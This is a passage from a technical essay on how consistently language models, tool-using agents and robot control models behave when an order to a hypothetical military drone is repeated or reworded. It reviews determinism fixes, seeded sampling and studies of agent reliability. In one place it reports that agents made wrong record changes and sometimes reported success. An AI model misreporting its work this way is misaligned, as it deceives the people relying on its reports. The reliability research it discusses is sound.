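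| Model | Steps MarginGate checks | Added time, MarginGate | Added time, LLM-42 | Added time, higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 4.9% | 9% | 70% | 133% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 18.6% | 29% | 65% | 354% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 29.2% | 50% | 51% | 347% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 15.1% | 24% | 48% | 374% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 49.5% | 85% | 72% | 345% |

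MarginGate saves almost no computation on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on the reasoning model in the last row it uses more computation than checking every step. The prototype probably inflates this overhead because it repairs a flip by restarting the answer from that point. Still, a developer would probably choose a reasoning model to interpret orders, and this one needed a threshold of 16.

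### Computing with more digits

The last column of the table shows LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that runs a model's matrix multiplications in float32, a more precise number format than bfloat16. Float32's rounding steps are 1/65,536 the size of bfloat16's, so two logits must be about 65,536 times closer together before rounding can reverse their order.

Higher precision therefore makes flips very rare without ruling them out, as Yuan and colleagues' own test showed. It is also by far the slowest of the three repairs. Most models in the table took about four and a half times as long with LayerCast, far more than the rough doubling people expect from float32.

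Finer rounding does have one advantage over fixing the order of addition, which is that it shrinks every rounding difference, whatever the cause. In that test, float32 removed most of the divergence even though both the chips and the batch sizes differed. Batch-invariant kernels completely remove the effect of the batch but don't reduce differences caused by a change of chip.

### When the chip, the software or the model changes

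Thinking Machines Lab says its own demonstrations may return a different value on another GPU or another version of PyTorch, the software library it used, though they will return that value every time. In Verma's experiment, replacing one mathematical library changed about half the texts. The recalculation in MarginGate is likewise repeatable only with the same model weights, input, decoding settings and kernels.

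A unit that flies two generations of drone, each with a different chip, could give both the same order and see one loiter and the other patrol. Each drone would repeat its own action every time, so testing either one alone would find nothing wrong.

Changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, affects its output much more than changing the chip, because it changes the logits themselves instead of only their last digits. No repair is meant to keep an answer the same when the weights change. People who rent a model may not know that it has changed, since, as Joshi and colleagues point out, providers can silently replace a model under the same name. They report that OpenAI lets customers send a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" output. OpenAI also returns a code, the system fingerprint, which helps customers notice changes on its side but doesn't let them restore the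 old system.

Identical output depends on keeping the weights, chip, libraries, kernels and settings unchanged. Anyone who wants to repeat a result years later has to keep all of them in working order.

### The case against a single answer

Joshi and colleagues published *Stochastic CHAOS* in January 2026, largely in response to Thinking Machines Lab. They write that "LLMs are not compilers" because a model assigns a probability to every possible text for each input, rather than having one right output. They argue that this whole distribution is what the model has learned, and that at temperature zero the user sees one path through it and mistakes that path for the model.

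They point out that a fixed answer hides how close the model was to giving another. It can also hide ability, as when the most probable line of reasoning leads to a wrong answer and slightly less probable lines lead to the right one. The most important consequence for weapons is that a fixed answer hides rare failures. The formula for the chance of at least one flip in a command also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in a set of samples. If one sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 16 samples have about a 15% chance of including a harmful one. If the most probable answer happens to be harmless, a tester who looks only at that answer records a risk of zero. Finally, identical output lets someone who has found an input that makes the model misbehave use it again and know that it will work.

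Joshi and colleagues tested seven models with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Phi-2, a small model, gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts at temperature zero, and to 75% at least once in eight samples. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill the figures were 3% and 28%. Joshi and colleagues divide the difference by the larger figure to get what they call the illusion index, the share of the risk that a test at temperature zero misses. It is 0.20 for Phi-2 and 0.89 for DeepSeek, and they conclude that these tests miss a larger share of the risk in more capable models.

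The evidence is much weaker than the paper's confident tone suggests. The caption of the table with these figures introduces its main finding with "In our simulations", and the caption of the table on reasoning refers to "simulated values". The text around both tables describes experiments on real models, so a reader can't tell which numbers were measured. The captions are also careless in other ways. One puts an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in a band from 0.89 to 0.96 but lists its scores as 0.80 and 0.86. Another describes a seven-billion-parameter Llama 3, a size that Meta did not release.

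Taken at face value, the figures also don't show that stronger models have more hidden failures. Among the five strongest models, the share of prompts that looked safe at temperature zero but produced a harmful answer within eight samples is nearly constant, at 25% to 27%. The index rises because visible failures fall from 30% to 3%, so the hidden failures make up a larger part of a smaller total. DeepSeek had the fewest harmful answers by either method.

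The comparisons are also uneven. The reasoning tests compare one answer at temperature zero with 16 sampled answers, and count a problem as solved if any of the 16 is right. One of the three problem sets consists of yes-or-no questions, on which 16 random guesses would almost always include a right answer. A drone would need a way to tell which of its 16 readings was right. The classification tests are fairer because they use a majority vote over ten answers, which a real system could do. With the vote, most models lost less accuracy under rewording, scoring roughly 0.05 to 0.15 higher on a scale where 1 means no loss. But ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and a few models did slightly worse with the vote on some tasks.

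The deeper problem is that the experiments compare temperature zero with sampling, while the dispute with Thinking Machines Lab is about a separate choice, whether the server's arithmetic should be repeatable. The lab itself used its kernels for a form of training that required the model to sample its answers and the arithmetic to be exact. A model that samples on a batch-invariant server still has the distribution of answers that Joshi and colleagues want to preserve.

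The probability calculation for rare failures still applies to any system that samples in use, because it relies only on basic probability. A test at temperature zero is therefore almost no guide to how a drone will behave at temperature 1. Testers should use the settings the system will have in the field.

### Sampling with a recorded seed

A system can sample and still repeat itself exactly if it records the seed of its random draws. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang does this. For each candidate token the software derives a pseudo-random number u between 0 and 1 from the seed, converts it into a quantity called Gumbel noise, and adds the noise to the token's logit divided by the temperature. It then takes the token with the highest total:

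$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

The shape of this noise ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. Suppose the logit is 1 for "loiter" and 0 for "patrol", and the temperature is 1. If the seed yields 0.5 for "loiter" and 0.9 for "patrol", the noise is 0.37 and 2.25. Adding the noise to the logits gives 1.37 and 2.25, so the drone patrols. Over many seeds, "patrol" is the result 26.9% of the time, as before, but this seed gives "patrol" every time anyone runs it.

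The reply to Joshi and colleagues is therefore that exact repetition does not require giving up the distribution. They partly accept this, since they recommend fixed random seeds for evaluations and list forensic analysis among the uses for which exact replay is essential. They oppose making a single repeatable answer the default. Gond and colleagues agree to some extent, and cite Joshi and colleagues when arguing that users should be able to request determinism for some requests and not others.

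The serving software has to give each request its own seed and generate noise that depends only on that seed and that request. PyTorch's standard sampling function does not meet this condition when it serves a whole batch, so SGLang replaced it. The server must also log the seed with each request.

Seeded sampling also needs repeatable arithmetic, even more than temperature zero does. Without sampling, a margin of 1 between "loiter" and "patrol" is wide enough that rounding will rarely reverse it. Sampling adds noise to both scores, and for some seeds the totals are nearly equal. If rounding shrinks the margin by one bfloat16 step, from 1 to 0.9375, the chance of "patrol" rises from 26.9% to 28.1%, and about 1.2% of seeds give a different action. A replay with a recorded seed on an ordinary server is therefore likely to succeed, but a failed replay would prove little. LLM-42 can prevent these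 mismatches because its checking pass can use the same seeded draw. MarginGate, as Chu and colleagues built it, covers only temperature zero, and a version for sampling would have to check the margin after adding the noise.

### What this does for the bridge order

The table covers several ways to run the model on the officer's order. It assumes that the whole input is the same on each of a hundred nights and that the arithmetic is repeatable, except in the last row.

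| Arrangement | Result over 100 nights | Can someone repeat a given night exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 100 loiters | Yes |
| Temperature 1, the same seed every night | 100 loiters or 100 patrols, depending on the seed | Yes |
| Temperature 1, a new recorded seed each night | About 73 loiters and 27 patrols | Yes |
| Temperature 1, no recorded seed, ordinary server | About 73 loiters and 27 patrols | No |

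A recorded seed helps investigators find out what happened, but it doesn't reduce the number of patrols. Only the first two arrangements make the drone consistent, and the reading it consistently follows may not be the one the officer wanted. If the officer meant a patrol, a drone at temperature zero gets the order wrong every time.

A repeatable error is easier to catch than a rare one. The unit will notice it on the first night and can change the order or the software, and a tester can find it in one run. The 4 to 16 samples that Joshi and colleagues recommend would usually miss an error that happens seven times in a thousand. But a repeatable error can affect a whole fleet. If twenty identical drones receive the order at once, all twenty make the same mistake at temperature zero, while at temperature 1 about five would probably differ from the rest and show that something was unclear.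 An enemy who learned which words or signs turn a loiter into a patrol could also rely on them, especially after capturing a drone to practise on. The defenders could likewise reproduce the fault and remove it.

The two sides' recommendations are fairly compatible here. A developer could sample the order several hundred times during testing, with recorded seeds, to learn how often the model chooses each reading, and then field the drone at temperature zero. Alternatively, the drone could sample five readings of every order and ask the officer whenever they differ. With a 73/27 split, the five would differ about 79% of the time. A majority vote, used in some of Joshi and colleagues' tests, would usually choose "loiter" and hide these differences, which are the most useful information in the samples.

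Identical output reduces the number of runs needed to test each wording. At a temperature of 0.2, testing one wording took about 450 runs. With temperature zero and repeatable arithmetic, one run shows what the drone will do with that exact input, so the remaining runs can be used to test other wordings, battery levels and tool lists.

The tester will need them, because none of the repairs stops a reworded order from producing a different action.

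## The same request given ten times to software agents

A server with repeatable arithmetic gives the same text for the same input, but a software agent seldom gets the same input twice. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and then choosing the next call. The bridge order might take four calls: find the bridge on a map, check the battery, take off, and loiter. A difference at any call can change the later ones.

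Researchers have run agents repeatedly on office tasks, such as sending e-mail, issuing refunds and operating desktop programs. These tests don't involve weapons, but the models answer requests with tool calls, as a model given a military order would.

### The same tools with different arguments

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 tasks to six models, ten times each. This produced 1,140 traces, each recording a run's tool calls and final reply. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, all now at least a generation old. The ten tools, which included a contact list, a calendar and an inbox, were simulations that always returned the same answer to the same input, so any variation came from the model and the servers running it. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers, so the study can't separate variation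 caused by sampling from variation caused by rounding.

Yagubyan used two main measures. Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names from two runs. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other, and divides by the length of the longer list:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer list}}$$

Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the score for a task is the average similarity across those pairs. If two drones both find the bridge, check the battery and take off, but one then loiters and the other patrols, one call in four differs and their similarity is 0.75.

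Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in two runs. It is the number of argument values the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. The calls `loiter(area="bridge", until="0600")` and `loiter(area="the bridge", until="0600")` share one value out of three, so they score 0.33. The score would also be 0.33 if the second call had "rail bridge" as its area and sent the drone to a different bridge.

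Averaged over all models and tasks, tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents mostly followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently. Part of the gap comes from how argument consistency pairs the calls. If one run adds an extra call at the start, the edit count used for sequence similarity rises by one, but every later call is compared with the wrong one and may share nothing with it. Yagubyan lists this among the study's limitations.

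The models differed most in procedure. Llama 3.3 had the lowest sequence similarity, at 0.71, and averaged 3.3 different tool sequences per task, while the other five models averaged between 1.6 and 2.2. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were identical.

### Vague requests

Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the other tasks, and argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72. The order "Watch the bridge until 0600" is also vague, since it doesn't specify how to watch.

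Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a request improves consistency more than changing the model does, but the study compares the two effects with statistics on different scales. In raw scores, vagueness lowered argument consistency by 0.20, while the best and worst models differed by 0.24 (0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.57 for GPT-4o). The effect of vagueness is better established, because the differences between models could be due to chance, but the data don't show that it is larger.

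Yagubyan also scored every trace as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. Pairings of a model and a task with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. This suggests that an operator could spot unreliable requests without knowing the right answers, by checking whether the agent keeps changing its procedure. However, the scoring of the vague tasks was lenient. Any use of the calendar tool counted as correct for the request about tomorrow's meetings, and by that standard both loitering and patrolling would be correct.

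When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two calls 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore proposes a monitor that compares the first two calls of each run with a reference sequence and flags any difference. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, and if divergence were spread evenly, two thirds of it would fall in the first two. So the result doesn't show that early calls are especially risky, and in the four-call bridge example the call that matters is the last. The claim that a deviating run is nearly three times as likely to fail also goes beyond the evidence, because the 90.2% and 61.2% describe groups of ten runs, not single runs that departed from the usual sequence.

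### When a different argument is a different action

Argument consistency did not predict correctness, and this finding matters most for orders. The correlation was 0.12, which is not statistically significant. Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign.

The scoring explains much of this. One task was to find Alice's e-mail address and tell her that the meeting had moved to 3pm. A run passed if it called the right tools, sent the message to an address beginning "alice@" and included "3pm" in the body. Any other change in wording lowered the consistency score without affecting correctness. The differences Yagubyan describes are of this kind, such as different search phrases, different date formats and "Alice" for "alice" in a lookup that ignores capitals. The agents were often what Joshi and colleagues call semantically stable, but the measure counted harmless rewording as disagreement.

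The statistics are also weaker than the word "benign" implies. Six models and 19 tasks give at most 114 pairings, so the measured correlation of 0.12 for arguments is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.30. The top of that range is close to the 0.32 correlation between sequence similarity and correctness, so the study can't rule out that arguments matter nearly as much as tools.

The arguments in an order are places, times and objects. `loiter(area="rail bridge", until="0600")` uses the right tool in the right format but leaves the other bridge unwatched. Changing "0600" to "1800" would be just as small a change in the text, and it would move the end time by twelve hours.

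Errors like this do occur in office work when the test checks what the agent changed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 14 commercial and open models on 507 business requests, such as altering a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. A program then checked the database for wrong, missing or extra changes. In one class of failure, the agent made a valid change that left the records wrong, for example by updating the wrong customer's record, and sometimes reported success. This class accounted for 27.8% of failures by o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, and 2.0% of failures by Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 failed about a third of its attempts, so it made such an error in roughly one attempt in 150. The class includes wrong actions as well as wrong arguments. Each failed attempt got only one label, so some wrong records may be counted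 in other classes.

To test whether Yagubyan's finding applies to military orders, researchers would have to repeat the study with tasks in which a wrong value is easy to choose, such as a map with two bridges a kilometre apart or a time that could be local or universal. The score would have to depend on where the aircraft went and when, much as Li and colleagues score the state of the database. People who know what the officer meant would need to judge which of the differing arguments mean the same thing, so that researchers could see how often a difference in wording is also a difference in meaning. Researchers would also need many more than ten runs per task to catch an error as rare as one in 150 attempts.

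### Consistency as a score

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers measure reliability separately from average performance. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

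Their measure of outcome consistency depends on p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

T is the number of tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64 on that task. The table also shows two other ways of describing the same agent, assuming that its runs are independent:

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance that two runs end alike | Chance that ten runs all succeed |
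|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 82% | 35% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 68% | 11% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 82% | practically 0 |
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 0 |

An agent that always fails scores as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, since operators can learn which tasks to withhold. But the score depends only on whether each attempt succeeds. A drone that is told to loiter, and instead patrols on Monday, lands on Tuesday and does nothing on Wednesday, would score 1 because it failed each time.

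Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases in the study. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Some of this lag may come from the formula for consistency. A model that goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time has improved, yet its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from failing the same tasks every time.

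The overall reliability score averages consistency with robustness (how well the agent copes with faults, changed formats and reworded requests) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its success). Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an overall score of 0.89, with an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829, which means that two runs of the same task ended alike roughly nine times in ten. Princeton's *Agent* page for the same model gives a combined consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA, against 0.84 on τ-bench. The customer service tasks in τ-bench allow only a limited set of actions, which may make them easier to repeat. Whether an order-reading drone is more like τ-bench or GAIA would depend on how many tools and choices its designers give it.

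Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench even though it broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The score depends on frequency multiplied by severity, so infrequent serious violations barely lower it. An older model, GPT-4o, did the judging, which adds some uncertainty. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The amount is an argument, which is a reason not to treat variation in arguments as harmless.

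### Succeeding every time

For someone who relies on an agent repeatedly, the most direct measure is how often it succeeds on all of k attempts, written pass^k. A related measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. Pass@10 suits a programmer who can check ten drafts and keep the best one, but a commander who gives the same order on ten nights needs pass^10 because the agent must succeed every night.

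*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. An agent called Agent S3, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% all ten times. It therefore had mixed results on about 42% of the tasks. The ten-attempt figures cover only this combination of agent and model. In tests with three attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 70.2% of the time on average and solved 61.2% of tasks every time. The corresponding figures were 57.6% and 45.4% for GPT-5, and 50.8% and 35.7% for Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model.

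If a task succeeded c times in n attempts, the estimate for k attempts is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With nine successes in ten attempts, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 for that task is 70%.

The average success rate is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent solves ten times out of ten. If GPT-5 had solved every task with the same probability of 57.6%, it would have solved only about 0.4% of them all ten times. The real figure is about 36% because the agent solves many tasks almost always and others almost never. An officer therefore cannot judge how reliably an agent will carry out a particular order from an average cited in an approval. An average can also stay the same when changes on individual tasks cancel out,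 as in Verma's mathematics problems. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on parts of user interfaces, GPT-5 mini worked from screen images alone and passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between the runs, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

*Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking tasks, states that pass^k gives the probability that k new attempts will all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed. Trials on a lightly loaded server are not independent because they repeat the same rounding, and an unannounced model update changes the setup.

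### Newer models

Later studies gave newer models the same kind of test. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) uses auditing tasks, and *CUA-SWE* (2026) uses visual software work, including games. The number of attempts differs between studies, so figures in the last column can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Model | Attempts per task | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
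| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 28% | 18% |
| *CUA-SWE*, game tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 37.9% | 34.5% |

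Claude Opus 5's 47.5% over 20 attempts is harder to reach than GPT-5's 36% over ten, though the tasks differ. A gap remains between success on one attempt and success on every attempt, however, and its size varies a great deal. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded far less often than GPT-6 Astra on the auditing tasks but had more tasks that it solved on every attempt, so choosing by average score would have meant choosing the less dependable model.

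GPT-6 Astra's consistency varies with the kind of task. It solved 34.5% of the game tasks on all three attempts, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3.4%. On the auditing tasks, the two models did equally well on a single attempt, but the older one solved more tasks all eight times (18% against 13%). In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests programming in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 9, though Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on more tasks (47 against 36). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most dependable model on the auditing tasks. A model's consistency seems to depend on the kind of task, so good results in programming or auditing are weak evidence of how consistently it reads orders.

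### What made agents steadier

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested the fix that Thinking Machines Lab proposed, running three smaller open models at temperature zero with batch-invariant arithmetic. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of tasks solved on all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. None of the three became fully repeatable. The second model, for example, succeeded on 29.0% of single attempts, and would have solved the same share of tasks on all three attempts if its runs had been identical. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer the models were operating, since a slightly different screen image is a different input. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of tasks solved every time fell from 61.2% to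 55.7%. A drone's inputs also vary, because the wind, the battery and the camera image change on every flight.

Clearer instructions helped all three of the larger models. When the researchers rewrote each task to state what the checking program would look for, the share of tasks solved on all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. The gains were larger when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after a failure and let the agent retry up to five times. GPT-5 then reached 63.2% and Kimi 2.5 63.4%. An officer has no checking program to copy from, and a drone can't redo the same night's flight. The nearest equivalent would be a question before take-off, such as whether to circle the bridge or fly along it.

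## The same instruction to a robot in different words

The software agents in those tests turned a request into tool calls, which a person can read. Many newer robots have no such step. They run a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which maps a camera image and an instruction directly to commands that control the robot's movements (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *WorldVLN*).

The output is a short block of numbers. For example, VLA-Adapter, a small model that steers a robot arm, outputs eight steps at a time, with seven numbers per step for the arm and its gripper. The robot carries out the block, the camera takes a new picture, and the model computes the next block from that picture and the same instruction. Several VLAs start each block from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so two runs of the same instruction can differ, as they can with sampled text.

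If the drone at the bridge ran on such a model, the officer's order would produce small displacements and turns instead of a command such as `loiter` or `patrol`. Someone would have to watch the flight path to learn which interpretation of the order the drone was following. A geofence would still work, but testers would have no function name whose margin they could measure, and investigators would find no command in the log. Software would also be unable to reduce several wordings to one command.

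### Six systems that tie until the wording changes

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks such as "put the bowl on the stove". A companion test, LIBERO-Para, changes only the wording of the instruction and keeps the task, starting position and criterion for success the same. Most of its 4,092 trials reword both the action and the object.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released models on both tests, three times each, without training them on the new wordings. Two of the six, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, a related design that also learns how a scene changes over time. The tasks are simulated household tasks, and "industrial" in the title refers to the companies behind several of the models.

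| Model | Success, standard wording | Success, reworded | How closely the run followed the official procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 71.3% | Faithfully |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 74.3% | Faithfully |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 51.2% | Faithfully |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 82.2% | Nearly |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 75.7% | Awaiting verification |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 70.5% | Awaiting verification |

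The six runs score within 1.6 points of each other on instructions in the standard wording, but up to 31 points apart on reworded ones. Among the three faithful runs, the gap is 1.4 points on the standard wording and 23 on the reworded instructions. A buyer who compared only the standard scores would have had no reason to prefer one run over another.

The size of the loss also depends on who writes the rewordings. Wang and colleagues also ran LIBERO-Plus, another LIBERO variant with its own set of altered instructions. The six models averaged 84.3% on those instructions, compared with 70.9% on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy ranked second on one and fifth on the other. An authority that required "90% success under rewording" would therefore also have to specify the rewordings.

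A model can also behave consistently when an instruction is reworded because it ignores the words. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, cite an earlier LIBERO experiment in which nonsensical instructions did not reduce accuracy, because the robot repeated a memorized movement regardless. They found something similar in π0.5, a leading VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. On tasks from its final round of training, convoluted instructions cut its success rate from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, it succeeded 52% of the time with the standard wording and 48% with the convoluted one, a difference too small to measure reliably. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where training has taught it to. A drone that flew the same patrol whatever the officer typed would therefore pass any rewording test that checked only for changes in behaviour.

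### One changed noun

Watts and Cui also looked for the smallest changes in wording that make a task fail. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and π0, the model before it, on a simulated copy of a real robot arm's workspace. They ran each phrase 50 times on π0.5 and at least 72 times on π0, with the same starting layouts for every phrase. π0.5 turned on a stove every time for "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". In another case, "fire up the stove" always worked and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success rate by 19 points and π0.5's by 56 points.

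Some edits had no consistent effect. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points. Lowercasing the first letter changes the tokens the model receives, though a person would fetch the same thing.

Watts and Cui searched for these cases and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5, they expected about 21 to look significant by chance. On tasks outside the final training round, 5% of pairs differed significantly, about the chance rate, compared with 44% on tasks in that round. The largest gaps are also far larger than chance would produce, since a 2% success rate means one success in 50 trials.

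The π0 model in these tests had already been trained on reworded instructions, and it still had trouble with ordinary speech. Watts and Cui asked acquaintances to watch a video of each task and request it of an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. From 37 submissions they got 392 phrases. π0 succeeded on 23.0% of attempts with these phrases, compared with 36.1% for the standard instructions. (There were only 12 standard instructions, so the second figure is rough.)

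### Fifteen ways to ask for an apple in a pan

All of these results come from simulation, but Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, tested π0.5 on a real arm with one task, moving an apple to a pan. They kept the apple in the same place and gave the robot 15 versions of the instruction, varying the synonyms, grammar, length, spelling and amount of detail.

π0.5 succeeded with "Put the red apple in the pan", "Grab the apple and set it on the pan" and "apple on pan". It failed with "Take the apple and place it onto the pan", with "Onto the pan, place the apple" and with a misspelled version. A long, rambling request worked, but a sentence of medium length did not, and neither did one that specified the angle of approach. Two of the 15 versions, such as "Move the apple", never mentioned the pan, so failing those is no fault. Of the 12 rewordings that did specify the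 task, seven failed.

Chen and colleagues do not state how many times they tried each wording. Each one either succeeded completely or failed completely, as it would if tried only once. If they did try each only once, some of the seven failures may be bad luck, and the table can't show which words cause failures. The results still make it unlikely that wording has no effect on π0.5.

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) found that the same model, π0.5, was much steadier. The researchers ran 13 simulated tasks 20 times each and changed how the instruction named the object. π0.5 stayed within five points of its original score, while success fell sharply for two other models, SmolVLA and OpenVLA. A test that uses only a few rewordings can therefore make the same model look either fragile or robust.

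Chen and colleagues gave the same 15 instructions to their own system, ARCHITECT, in which a language model writes a short program from named functions such as "move to this pose". It succeeded on 13 of the 15. This is some evidence that a readable step between instruction and movement helps a robot handle rewording. However, the comparison may overstate ARCHITECT's advantage, because in the main experiments a person had first corrected its programs up to five times for each task.

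### Which stage fails

In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) argue that the language stage of a vision-language-action model still captures the task when the wording changes, but the stage that produces movement then mishandles it. If they are right, engineers could fix the movement stage without teaching the model more phrases.

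They first compared the robot's movements on ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so the robot could identify the task only from the instruction. For each reworded instruction, they checked which of the ten standard instructions produced the most similar movement. The correct one was closest for 94% of rewordings in π0.5, 68% in VLA-Adapter and 52% in SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. The movements therefore still depended on the task after rewording, though in VLA-Adapter nearly a third of rewordings produced a movement closer to that of another task. These averages include successful trials, so they don't show that the movements still depended on the task in the trials that failed.

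The second piece of evidence comes from an experiment Yin and Zhang ran on VLA-Adapter. The model's language stage passes lists of numbers, called features, to a separate network that computes the movement in 24 blocks. Yin and Zhang gave the model a standard instruction and a reworded version in the same scene. Just before the last block, they replaced the language features of the reworded run with those of the standard run. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%, and the difference between the two movements shrank by 96.8%. When they inserted features from a different task, the movement shifted towards that task.

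This is strong evidence that the features entering the last block control the movement. It does not prove Yin and Zhang's further claim that the task information had survived the language stage, because the inserted features came from the standard wording and already contained the right answer. The swap would have worked just as well if the reworded features had contained nothing about the task. It also replaces the language stage's output, so the result is at least as consistent with a fault in that stage as with one after it.

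A less prominent experiment supports their claim better. On eight tasks, Yin and Zhang estimated 32 directions in which rewording typically shifts the features, then removed them from the features on two other tasks. Removal adds no information about the task, so any improvement must come from information the features already contained. The gap between the movements fell by almost half, while removing 32 random directions left it unchanged. Success rose from 55% to 90%, but with only 20 trials in each condition, the true rate after removal could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

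The other two models behaved differently. Swapping features at the best single layer recovered 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Yin and Zhang set three conditions in advance for a breaking point common to all designs, and no model met all three. Their account fits VLA-Adapter, which has a separate movement stage, but does not explain why π0.5 fails on "hot plate".

### Rewriting, choosing and rebuilding

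Watts and Cui's remedy is to rewrite each instruction in words the robot handles well. They scored thousands of phrases on training tasks and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". At the start of each task, another model rewrites the instruction once, following these rules. AeroBridge-TTA's front end does something similar with a fixed list of drone tasks.

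When the rewriter used the rules, π0's success on people's own phrases rose from 23% to roughly 28%. Some of that gain came from the rewriting itself, since a rewriter without the rules also helped. π0.5's success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on familiar tasks and did not change on unfamiliar ones. The rewriting takes about 4 to 20 seconds.

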